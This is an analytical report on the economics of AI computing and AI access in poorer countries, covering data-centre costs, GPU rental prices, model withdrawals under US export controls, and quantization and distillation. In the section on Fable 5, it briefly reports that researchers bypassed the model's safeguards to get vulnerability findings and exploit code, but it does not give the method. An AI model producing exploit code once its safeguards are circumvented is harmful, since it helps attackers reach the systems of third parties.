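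The size of the sovereignty premium is the weakest part of the model. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) lists the paper's data, which include scores for the rule of law and the quality of regulation, but not the discounts that buyers actually demand from countries they distrust. The premium is therefore probably closer to an informed assumption than a measurement. But the general conclusion does not need an exact figure, since a premium of 20 percent would cancel even the largest cost advantage.

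### The cost of lost hours

A chip ages whether or not it has power. If a machine works for a fraction *a* of the hours (its availability), its hardware cost per useful hour is multiplied by 1/*a*, so 10 percent downtime raises that cost by 11 percent. Since hardware is 90 percent of the cost in Lokshin's model, total cost rises by about 10 percent, nearly as much as the low estimate of the whole gap between countries. In the table's example, where buildings and finance also cost money during an outage, the loss is 13 cents an hour, about the same as the electricity bill.

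Operators can avoid most of this by running generators. During Kenya's five hours of daily load-shedding, leaving the chips idle would add about 32 cents to the cost of each useful GPU-hour, while running on diesel would add about 11 cents. These figures use illustrative prices of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for grid power and 45 cents for diesel. Diesel for one H100 costs some 76 cents an hour, well below the $2.74 selling price of a GPU-hour, so a sensible operator will run the generators and accept a higher power bill. But even 11 cents is more than the roughly 7-cent spread in electricity costs among Lokshin's twenty cheapest producers.

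Customers bear part of the risk if the backup fails. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, warns that two cloud companies that charge the same price per GPU-hour can deliver very different amounts of useful work, partly because of downtime.

Lokshin's model seems to allow for unreliable power only loosely, if at all. The data files include a grid-reliability index, but it combines a governance score, Lokshin's own rating of each grid and an adjustment for sanctions, with no measured outages. The index is not a listed input to the main table of country costs, though it may affect results elsewhere in the model. If production costs leave out outages, the true cost gap between countries is wider than 12 to 20 percent, and some countries with cheap power and bad grids are not cheap places to run computing. That would strengthen Lokshin's conclusion about exports, but more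 of the explanation would be the physical grid rather than trust.

### How long a data centre takes to open

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimated the value over twelve years of the same 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. In their model, time matters more than any other cost factor. In the United States, where the data centre would be worth roughly $10 billion, opening a year late would reduce that value by about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by $441 million. Delay is expensive because a site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month.

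A project takes an estimated 22 months to start operating in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude early planning and land permits, which can take years. The data center company Colt needed six years from buying the land to opening a 100 MW site in Mumbai.

The Carnegie model is of little use for the poorest countries, because India is the only one of its ten countries with a low average income and none is in Africa. It also assumes that a large technology company pays for every site at a cost of capital of about 6 percent, which excludes the financing gap that Lokshin found. Lokshin's data files do not include construction times. Construction delays matter most for Microsoft when it chooses between Texas and Germany, while a Kenyan company planning its own data centre first has to find financing.

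Demand affects the result more than either. In the Carnegie model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, while the UAE's total advantage over the United States is 3.5 percent.

### Chip shortages and rental prices

Lokshin's cost calculation uses a world price for hardware, but that price doesn't help a buyer who can't get the chips. Very few companies make them. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* reports that Nvidia has an estimated 88 percent of the market for AI GPUs, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

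Demand for GPUs jumped in early 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), AI developers' revenue and fundraising grew quickly, more people used open-weight models, and customers rushed to rent any GPUs they could find. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract, which had fallen to $1.70 in October 2025, rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Memory chips, fibre-optic cable and gas turbines also became more expensive. The shortage continued into the autumn, when the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17 to 21 percent, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

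Suppliers generally give priority to customers that commit early to large quantities. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Small firms and universities depend most on on-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, and it had sold out by the spring.

South Africa has the same problem on a small scale. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs and so competes with the firms it describes, reported in 2026 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered no H100 or newer chips there that customers could order online. The African company Cassava has 3,000 GPUs at a South African site, but had committed them to governments and large companies. American export rules can also keep chips out of some countries altogether.

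Any single "African price" is hard to interpret. Sarah Rees, who runs the price-tracking firm Signwl, told allAfrica that renting an H100 chip in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, 85 percent above a global average of $7.32. That average is at least twice what other trackers found. emma (2026), a cloud-management company, put the median on-demand price at $3.61 in the same month, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gave $2.82 that spring for a mix of short-term and contract prices.

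| Price of an H100 | Source | Date | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | 2.35 |
| Mix of short-term and contract prices | SemiAnalysis | Spring 2026 | 2.82 |
| Median on-demand price, over 40 companies | emma | May 2026 | 3.61 |
| "Global average" | Signwl | May 2026 | 7.32 |
| Africa | Signwl | May 2026 | 13.55 |
| Actual transactions | EconoTimes | October 2026 | 2.74 |
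| Median advertised price, 34 companies | EconoTimes | October 2026 | 3.53 |

Signwl probably gives more weight to the list prices of the largest cloud companies, which emma puts at $3.50 to $7 an hour. The African price is nearly four times emma's median, rather than 85 percent higher. But that price may reflect only a handful of offers, because so few H100s are for rent on the continent.

Rees attributes the price gap to limited supply and expensive energy, but energy can explain only a little of it. A site running entirely on diesel at 45 cents per kilowatt-hour, with Africa's average power usage effectiveness, would spend about $1.04 an hour to power an H100. That is a sixth of the $6.23 difference between Signwl's two prices. Limited supply and a lack of competition are more likely causes. African developers can also avoid the $13.55 price by renting abroad for about a quarter as much,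 if their work tolerates the delay.

Newer chips cost much more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price of Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, at $9.52 an hour in late November. SemiAnalysis put it at $3.68 in April. The two firms measure prices differently, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

High rental prices for computing make cheap electricity matter even less. When an hour of computing sells for twice what it costs to produce, saving a few cents on power matters little compared with getting the chips and switching them on. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) gives this as the reason developers facing long waits for a grid connection plan their own gas plants.

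### Malaysia, India and the Gulf states

Malaysia, India and the UAE have all attracted large data-centre projects, for partly different reasons.

The Carnegie model, which emphasises speed, ranks India fifth of ten despite its low construction and labour costs. New long-distance power lines there take 30 to 36 months, not counting delays from land disputes. If companies could build in India as fast as in the UAE, it would rank second. Google has nevertheless already committed $15 billion to the country, most likely because the market is large and the government wants the investment and has promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047.

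Malaysia ranks only in the middle of Lokshin's cost ranking. Much of its data centre growth is in Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore, so data centres there can serve Singaporean customers with hardly any delay. Residents have begun to object to the speed of the expansion.

The UAE has cheap energy, so its lead in attracting AI computing does not by itself show that energy is unimportant. But it also has a government that can order state-owned power companies to connect AI projects first, and plenty of capital to pay for them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute its lead mostly to speed, and calculate that a hot climate adds only about $60 million to a data centre's lifetime costs.

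The war with Iran might change this. In one scenario, a six-month delay to projects and moderately higher construction and insurance costs would put the UAE about 1.7 percent behind the United States. In another, a year's delay and higher costs would put it 7.8 percent behind, in sixth place. By one estimate, the price of insuring $100 million of property in the Gulf against war had already risen nineteen-fold, to $5 million.

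All three places have something that Kyrgyzstan lacks, either many customers close by or a rich state prepared to pay. Kenya had geothermal power at Olkaria but neither of those, and the project stalled over state guarantees that G42 reportedly wanted for the full expansion. Lokshin nevertheless counts Kenya among the countries that have attracted billion-dollar investments, so announced sums are a poor measure of success. Comparing three places picked because they succeeded also can't separate the effect of demand from that of speed or trust, since investors who expect customers will push harder for permits and power lines.

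Another World Bank study, *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), found that exporters of cloud services tend to have many skilled specialists, little regulatory friction and low risk. *Data as a Commodity*, a World Bank blog post about the study, argues that cloud services are becoming so alike that companies will compete mainly on cost and reliability. In that case, low-cost producers would benefit only if they were also reliable.

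### Public spending on domestic computing

Governments that want data centres usually offer tax breaks, cheap power or guarantees, or buy the chips themselves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a strong case for hosting computing domestically. A government can tax a data centre on its territory, inspect it and require it to keep certain data in the country. In a crisis, a foreign provider might cut off or ration access. If AI moves income from workers to companies, countries without those companies could also lose tax revenue.

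Training a usable national model costs far less than training a leading one. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable model for $8 million to $14 million with H100 chips, or $19 million to $32 million with older A100s. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and projections that it will reach $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. It also notes that copying an older model keeps getting cheaper.

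A government can train a model without a domestic data centre by renting chips abroad and bringing the finished model home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a local data centre does not guarantee control, because a site that Microsoft builds in Kenya would still be largely foreign-operated and would need foreign chips and updated models.

The argument against spending is mainly financial. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) points out that many developing countries already have high public debt and often measure the full cost of such policies poorly. It recommends better governance and conditions that let businesses put AI to use. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) also puts using AI ahead of building the largest models, but adds that countries need to adapt imported tools to local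 languages and needs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want more data centres in democracies, but oppose energy subsidies and tax cuts for such a lucrative industry.

The cost formula shows why cheap power is a weak incentive. In the example, halving the electricity price from 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to 4 saves about 7 cents per GPU-hour. A state guarantee that lowered an operator's cost of capital from 16 percent to 6 would save about 40 cents. Guarantees are therefore much more effective, but taxpayers bear the loss if customers never come.

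Tech Policy Press published a more selective proposal in August 2026, which is that governments should spend on whatever gives them bargaining power, since no treasury can pay for every part of the AI industry. Bargaining power here means having things that foreign companies and governments would find hard to do without. This is sensible advice for a country with a large market or scarce minerals, but a small country that has only cheap electricity probably has nothing of this kind to offer, because foreign companies can buy power in many other places.

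A government that buys its own chips has to use them enough to make buying cheaper than renting. In the example, an H100 financed at 6 percent a year becomes cheaper than renting one at $2.74 an hour only if it is in use more than about 46 percent of the time. At a financing rate of 16 percent, the threshold rises to 61 percent. Maintenance and staff costs would raise both thresholds.

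## Using models hosted abroad

Someone in Nairobi can avoid the problems that delayed the data centre at Olkaria by using a model on a server in Virginia. They need only a charged phone, a signal and, for the better models, a way to pay in dollars. Any of these can be missing, and the provider or its government can also withdraw the model.

### Electricity at each end of a request

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) gathers 134 published estimates of the electricity that one AI task uses in a data centre, and adjusts them so that they all count the servers and the building's overheads. It puts a short chat answer at 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), within a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. Google researchers reported one of the few real measurements in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). They divided the electricity used by the Gemini chatbot's servers by the number of prompts,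 and got 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025, which is close to the *TokWatt* figure. Counting only the busy AI chips would have given 0.10 Wh, and differences in what is counted explain much of the disagreement between published figures.

A reasoning answer, for which the model writes long hidden working before it replies, uses about 4.7 Wh. This figure is much less certain, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study.

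Fewer measurements cover the phone's own power use. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a phone that ran a model to polish text with a phone that sent the same job to a server. The phone running the model drew at least 1.38 times as much power. The saving from using a server could therefore be as little as 28%, presumably because the screen and other parts draw power either way.

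Zou and colleagues give relative figures, so comparing the phone with the server requires an assumption. If the phone draws 2 watts while its owner reads, it uses roughly 0.05 Wh for a 400-token answer, which takes about 85 seconds to read at the average speed they cite, 4.8 tokens a second. The data centre uses about seven times as much for a short answer and nearly a hundred times as much for a reasoning answer.

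The table compares Bahi's figures with the capacity of a phone battery, about 12 Wh. The last column assumes that each of Kenya's roughly 55 million people makes one such request a day.

| Request | Electricity at the data centre | Equivalent in phone charges | Average demand, one a day per Kenyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 3% of a charge | 0.8 MW |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 39% of a charge | 11 MW |
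| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 10 charges | 284 MW |
| Task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 12 charges | 344 MW |

Kenya's grid could easily supply the electricity needed if everyone in the country asked chatbots short questions. Ten reasoning answers per person per day would need about 108 MW, slightly more than the first phase at Olkaria, and one agent task per person per day would take 14 percent of the country's record peak demand. When the models are hosted abroad, that load falls on another country's grid. Bahi's figures leave out the electricity used by the network between the phone and the server, so the true total is somewhat higher.

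A phone can write a short answer itself without using much battery. According to *AgentStop* (2026), a model with 2 billion parameters uses about 0.1 percent of an iPhone 14 Pro's charge for every 100 tokens. However, the two phones tested in *The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) used on average three times as much energy per token as a server handling many requests at once. A server can also hold a far larger model, which is the stronger reason to use one.

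### What can fail between the phone and the server

A mobile mast needs electricity all day, and most have batteries for when the grid fails. During South Africa's load-shedding in 2019, the operator MTN said that its batteries lasted six to 12 hours but needed 12 to 18 hours to recharge. Kenya's five-hour evening cuts would leave enough time for recharging, at 19 hours. Where the grid works for only four hours a day, the batteries cannot fully recharge, so the operator has to run the mast on diesel or solar power or let it shut down. A blackout long enough to shut down a mast may also leave nearby phones without charge.

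Most traffic between continents travels through submarine cables. On 14 March 2024, four of them (WACS, MainOne, SAT-3 and ACE) failed off Côte d'Ivoire, probably after the seabed moved. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, measured connectivity at about 4 percent of normal in Côte d'Ivoire, 14 percent in Benin, 17 percent in Liberia and 25 percent in Ghana. Ghana's communications regulator expected repairs to take at least five weeks, but many users regained service sooner because operators moved traffic to other cables, including a newer one that Google had built.

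The same cuts slowed Microsoft's cloud regions in South Africa, thousands of kilometres away, because damage in the Red Sea had already reduced capacity on the eastern route. A data centre on the same continent as its users therefore doesn't remove the risk from cable cuts, though it helps those who can reach it over land. Places served by only one cable are the most exposed.

Distance also adds delay. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, so a round trip between Nairobi and the American east coast, over perhaps 16,000 kilometres of cable each way, takes at least 160 milliseconds. That hardly matters for text, because a server that produces 50 tokens a second takes eight seconds to write a 400-token answer, which takes ten times as long to read. The delay matters more in spoken conversation, where people usually leave only about a fifth of a second between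 turns. If an agent consults a database in Nairobi 100 times while its model runs in Virginia, the cable adds at least 16 seconds, which is tolerable for most jobs.

### The price for a low-income user

In July 2025, the World Bank classified countries as low-income if their average income was $1,135 a year or less, or about $95 a month. OpenAI priced ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in 2023, and several rivals copied that price. A $20 subscription would take 21 percent of a $95 monthly income, compared with about 0.3 percent of the average American income. Even ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan launched in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees (about $4.60), would take nearly 5 percent. Most people in a poor country earn less than the average, and many who use mobile money have no bank card that works abroad.

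Free versions avoid this, but they have tighter limits and often weaker models. A local developer can also pay by the token and resell the service in small amounts, in which case the price depends partly on the user's language. The *tokeniser*, the software that cuts text into tokens, learns its units from a large body of text that is mostly in English and a few other languages. It stores common English words whole but breaks words in less common languages into fragments, sometimes smaller than a letter. Each letter of the Ge'ez script, used to write Amharic, takes three bytes, and in the worst case each byte becomes a token.

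*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that token counts for the same text translated into many languages differed by up to 15 times. Tokenisers have improved since. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages under the old and new tokenisers. The ratios below compare each language with English.

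| Language | Tokens with the GPT-4 tokeniser | Ratio | Tokens with the GPT-4o tokeniser | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 53 | 2.0 | 26 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 90 | 3.3 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 5.4 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 5.9 | 45 | 1.9 |

The new tokeniser removed most of the penalty for these languages. But the comparison used a single sentence chosen by the seller, and the list included no language native to sub-Saharan Africa, so the remaining penalty for Amharic or Yoruba could well be larger.

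Suppose someone asks ten questions a day, each with 300 tokens of input and 400 of output when written in English. At illustrative prices, a cheap model costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and a leading model costs ten times as much.

| Monthly cost of 300 questions | Cheap model | Share of $95 | Leading model | Share of $95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | $0.41 | 0.4% | $4.05 | 4% |
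| Telugu, GPT-4o tokeniser (×1.9) | $0.77 | 0.8% | $7.70 | 8% |
| Telugu, GPT-4 tokeniser (×5.9) | $2.39 | 2.5% | $23.90 | 25% |

The choice of model affects the bill more than the language does, at least with a recent tokeniser. Hidden reasoning also adds to the bill, because providers charge for it as output. If the leading model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the English speaker's bill would rise from $4 to about $22 a month. An ordinary person in a low-income country can afford a cheap hosted model, but not regular use of a strong reasoning model unless someone else pays.

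Data charges add little to the cost of text exchanges with a model. If each exchange moves 50 kilobytes, mostly overhead from the app, 300 of them use 15 megabytes. At $4 for 2 gigabytes, that costs about 3 cents. Sending a 2-megabyte photo with every question would raise the data cost to about $1.20, three times the bill for the cheap model itself. The data plan itself is the larger cost. The UN's Broadband Commission aims for basic plans that cost less than 2 percent of monthly income, and in most low-income countries they cost more.

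### A maths tutor on WhatsApp

Rori, a maths tutor for African schoolchildren, avoids most of these costs by working through WhatsApp, which many people already have and which needs little data. Each short lesson gives an explanation followed by practice questions. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of about 1,000 students in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools in Ghana. One group used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week on top of its normal maths lessons, and the other had only the normal lessons.

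After eight months, the scores of students with Rori had grown by 0.37 standard deviations more than the comparison group's, roughly enough to lift an average student above 64 percent of that group. The Learning Agency's *Rori the Empathetic Math Tutor Transforming Student Confidence* gives the gap as 11 percentage points. Rori cost about $5 per student, a quarter of the price of one month of ChatGPT Plus.

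The result is promising, but the students with Rori spent an extra hour a week on maths, so some of the gain may come from the practice and not from the tutor. All the schools belonged to Rising Academies, a private network that also developed Rori, and a public school with fewer staff might not keep the sessions going. The $5 is the cost of adding one more student to an existing service, and a school without phones or a signal would have to pay for those first.

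J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a larger randomised trial in Ghana that tests whether the gains hold in other kinds of school. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials in advance, lists a plan for 24 schools. A later entry lists 1,260 students with Rori and 1,271 without it. The Learning Agency reports that more than 100,000 students in Africa have used Rori.

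### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A user who has paid and has a connection still depends on the provider. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending computer systems.

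On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two of its models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described it as an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

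The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including small models of its own and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but its partners and the government also reviewed the evidence, so it had little room to invent the result.

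The law was also unsettled. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably used rules on technology exports, which let it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by letter, without public consultation. A control on the model's parameters alone would not have affected ordinary users, because the parameters never leave Anthropic's servers. It is much less clear whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing law was enough.

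On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had reopened Mythos to a set of American organisations but was still negotiating access for others, including its international partners. Fable came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to an older model.

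The outage lasted nearly three weeks. Firms that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, and *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that they had no warning and usually no contractual remedy. Ordinary plans for a supplier's failure did not cover this, because nothing at Anthropic had broken and the company could not end the outage. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

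Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. This seems right about the motive, since the withdrawal also cut off Americans, including the National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. But a bank in Nairobi loses the service whatever the motive, and an accidental cut-off is, if anything, harder to predict than a hostile one.

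For most people in poor countries the direct effect was probably small. The models had been out for three days, older ones still worked, and when Fable returned, Anthropic included it only in paid plans and later charged extra for it. The lasting effect is on anyone who plans to build a business or public service on the newest models. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had still not published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. If that is right, foreign customers cannot find out in advance which models Washington might hold back.

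### Country lists and usage limits

Providers also decide where they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from places not on its list, including China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies in any country if owners from unsupported regions hold more than half the shares. The lists depend more on sanctions and security concerns than on how poor a country is, and most African countries are on both. But a provider can remove a country from its list much faster than that country can build a data centre.

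Usage limits affect far more people. When demand exceeds a provider's supply of chips, it can raise prices, cap use or serve some customers first. After Fable returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits to use it. Anthropic did not cite a chip shortage, though a shortage would produce this kind of cap followed by an extra charge. The rule was the same in every country, but the same dollar price is generally harder to afford in Lagos than in London.

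### Buying from several providers

The usual response to these risks is to buy from more than one provider, so that the customer can switch if one fails or withdraws a model. An individual can easily do this by installing a second app, but a firm has to test its instructions on every model it might switch to, which takes more work in languages that some models handle badly.

How well the hedge works depends on what the suppliers have in common. Suppose each provider is unavailable for a share *p* of the time for reasons of its own, and something that stops all of them, such as a cable cut, happens for a share *s*. With *n* providers:

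share of time with no service = s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

If each provider is down 2 percent of the time on its own, and failures that affect all providers occur 1 percent of the time, a customer with one provider loses service for about 11 days a year. A second provider cuts that to 3.8 days, and a third saves only a few more hours. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones give the same pattern. The second provider helps a lot, and further ones help little because the shared failures remain. During the undersea cable failures of March 2024, a second American chatbot would have been almost no help to someone in Côte d'Ivoire.

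Government orders can also affect more than one provider at once. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and the administration did not approve one until 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. So for several days neither company's newest model was on general sale. Customers of both companies would still have had the older models, which are a good fallback for most work.

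Chinese suppliers answer to a different government, so adding one protects better against an order from Washington than adding another American supplier. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published an opinion piece arguing that the ban pushed European and Asian customers toward Chinese suppliers. Politis reported that a model the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June could match the latest American models on one security task.

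The gap was still wide on harder security tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a joint British and American government test in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest American models. Testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have noticed a smaller gap. The difference would hardly matter to a shop or a school, though it might matter to a bank's security team.

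Beijing could also restrict its companies' future models, for instance if someone used them to attack Chinese interests. A customer who buys from both countries would be cut off only if both governments acted at about the same time, which is less likely than either acting alone. Neither government can recall a downloaded open-weight model, so a firm with a copy can keep working during an export ban if it has a machine that can run it.

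## Making models small enough for scarce hardware

Whether a machine can run a downloaded model depends mainly on its memory, which must be large enough to hold the model and fast enough for the machine to produce answers at a useful speed.

### Memory and writing speed

All of a model's parameters have to fit in memory:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 3 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 GB, which a mid-range phone can hold. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits each, more than 900 times as much. The released files total about 1.56 TB because some parameters are stored with more bits.

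A running model also needs memory for the conversation so far and for its software. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software. On Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU with 32 GB, that leaves space for about 40 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. A model that reasons at length may write 20,000 tokens, which lowers the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

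Writing speed depends on how fast the chip can read its memory, because it reads the parameters again for every token:

highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters read per token

Bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver each second. A good phone might deliver 50 GB a second, so the 3-billion-parameter model could write at most 33 tokens a second, about seven times as fast as people read. On a cheap phone that delivers 15 GB a second, it could write at most 10 tokens a second. An answer in Telugu takes nearly twice as many tokens as the same answer in English, so it would take nearly twice as long to write.

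Kimi K3 is a *mixture of experts*. Most of its parameters sit in 896 groups, and it uses only 16 of them for each token. NVIDIA (2026) puts the active parameters at 104 billion, or 52 GB at 4 bits, which would allow about one token a second on the good phone, if the phone could hold the model at all. Counting the full 1.4 terabytes would give one token every 28 seconds, which is too pessimistic. A machine needs enough memory for all of a model's parameters, but the number of active parameters limits its speed.

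In practice, Kimi K3 needs a data centre or something close to one. The *Kimi K3* guide for vLLM, a popular free program for running AI models, lists eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs as the minimum, and several machines of that size for real traffic. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips. Eight H100s at the illustrative $40,000 each would cost $320,000, and GB300s are newer and faster.

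An online post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes a cheaper setup that keeps the model in the ordinary memory of an old two-processor server and gives a GPU part of the work. Such memory delivers at most roughly 400 GB a second, which would limit the model to about 8 tokens a second. That is faster than people read, but Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and a user would wait more than four minutes for 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

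Most firms in Nairobi would therefore still use Kimi K3 over a network. Because its weights are open, they could choose among hosting companies, and no single provider could cut them off.

### Quantization

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per parameter. *Quantization* rounds the parameters so that each takes fewer bits, often 8 or 4. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so the software splits the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scale.

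Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.7. The software sets the scale to 0.1, divides each parameter by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number between −8 and 7. A parameter of 0.234 is stored as 2, which the chip reads back as 0.2. If the block also contained a value of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1, and 0.234 would become 0. Because one unusually large value can make smaller ones in its block round to 0, better methods treat such values separately. The scales also take up space, and Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits instead of 0.5.

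Quantization also raises the maximum speed, because the chip has less data to read. At 16 bits, the 3-billion-parameter model takes 6 GB and could write at most 8 tokens a second on the good phone, compared with 33 at 4 bits. Going well below 4 bits saves more memory, but Epoch AI warns that the answers usually become significantly worse.

A developer can limit the loss of accuracy from quantization by rounding the parameters during training, so that the model adjusts to the rounding errors. Moonshot did this in the later stages of training Kimi K3, according to NVIDIA. The model's 1.4 terabytes are therefore its size after quantization, and users cannot expect to shrink it by another factor of four.

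### Distillation

Quantization compresses an existing model. *Distillation* trains a new, smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher.

The developer first gives the teacher a large set of prompts and collects its output. This may be only the text, or may include the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information. If a prompt describes yellow patches on a cassava leaf, the teacher might give "mosaic" 70 percent, "streak" 25 percent and "rust" 5 percent, but the text would probably contain only "mosaic".

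The student then predicts the same token, and the training software measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. It usually does this with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which it can calculate in either direction, adding up over all possible tokens:

forward divergence = sum of teacher × ln(teacher ÷ student)

reverse divergence = sum of student × ln(student ÷ teacher)

Suppose the student gives the three words probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent. The forward divergence is 0.26 and the reverse is 0.37. The reverse is higher because the student gave 30 percent to "rust", which the teacher rated as unlikely. According to *Learning What to Imitate* (2026), training on the forward divergence pushes the student to cover all the words the teacher rates as possible, while training on the reverse mainly penalizes it for favoring words the teacher rates as improbable. The software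 adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the divergence and repeats this over many tokens.

In a newer variant, *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token, so the training corrects the student's own mistakes. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that this can fail when teacher and student are badly matched, and that training can become unstable on long answers. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) traces the instability to large differences between the probabilities the two models assign to tokens. This is a problem for anyone trying to transfer a very large model's abilities to one small enough to run on a phone.

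The variant also requires access to the teacher's probabilities. The full calculation in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step, although the researchers used only 16 tokens per step. Companies that sell closed models generally return text and at most a few probabilities, so outsiders mostly have to train on the text.

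Student models learn skills from a teacher model more easily than they learn facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this with four student models trained on 20,000 artificial prompts. When the teacher had a new skill, all four students went from almost no exactly correct answers to more than 95 percent. When the teacher had new facts, none got much beyond 30 percent, and they spread their guesses over answers they could not tell apart. The exact percentages depend on the invented tasks. A student trained on the teacher's text might absorb more facts, but only those the text mentions.

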